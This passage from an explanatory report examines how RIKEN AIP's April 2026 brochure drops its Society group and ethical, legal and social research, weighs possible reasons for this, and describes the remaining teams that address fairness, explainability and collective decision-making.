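In the new brochure, Sugiyama presents the reorganisation as preparation for the center's next phase. He cites the rapid spread of AI in science, industry and public infrastructure, and adds in the Japanese version that countries are investing heavily in AI as a national strategy. He does not mention the Society group or explain why three of its teams are missing.

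The simplest interpretation is that RIKEN kept the technical units and dropped the study of law and culture. This fits five of the six cases but not Hasida's team, which also developed technology. Alternatively, the directors may have retired or moved, or their appointments may have ended with the project. A missing entry in a list does not show which explanation is right or whether the researchers stopped their work. Many members of the three teams were visiting scientists, so they may well have continued at their universities.

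### The new mission and what remains of social questions

RIKEN AIP's brochures from 2020 to 2025 all include research on ethical, legal and social issues in their introductions to the center. The April 2026 introduction omits this research and lists three aims: mathematical foundations for trustworthy AI, AI combined with scientific fields, and intelligence that works in the physical world. The center still hopes to support the "sound and sustainable development of the AI era", but through basic technology.

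Trust remained a concern, and RIKEN gave the Mathematical Intelligence Group the task of making AI more reliable, interpretable and safe. This continues the approach in the 2022 plan, which treated some ethical problems as mathematical ones. It may produce better tools, such as ways to measure how uncertain a model's prediction is, but mathematics cannot determine how much uncertainty a hospital or court should accept.

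The description of Arai's unit changed in a similar way. In 2025, RIKEN AIP described the unit's subjects as transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy, and mentioned joint research with the social sciences and humanities. The 2026 brochure mentions privacy and fairness, and lists only fields of computing as sources of the unit's methods. The unit may still work with social scientists, but its stated purpose no longer includes this.

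Some of the center's other teams also study questions that matter to society. Ayumi Igarashi's Computational Social Choice Team, in the mathematical group, studies how people can make good collective decisions. The team looks for fair and efficient ways to divide tasks, property or medical resources, and wants to use the same theory to build fair AI systems. If two hospitals need the same scarce medicine, an algorithm could divide it by a rule that both have reason to consider fair. Someone must still define "fair", because dividing the medicine equally can give a very different result from dividing it according to need.

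Hitomi Yanaka's Explainable AI Team, in the physical group, studies how AI systems acquire meaning and draw conclusions. The team combines methods from the sciences and humanities, and aims to give explanations that people find convincing. The Robot System Team also hopes to work with the humanities, and the Domain Intelligence Group wants to use AI in fields that include the human and social sciences.

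Igarashi's and Yanaka's teams already belonged to the technical groups in 2025, so RIKEN did not create them to replace the Society group. None of the 38 teams and units in the April 2026 brochure focuses mainly on law, public policy or the cultural effects of AI.
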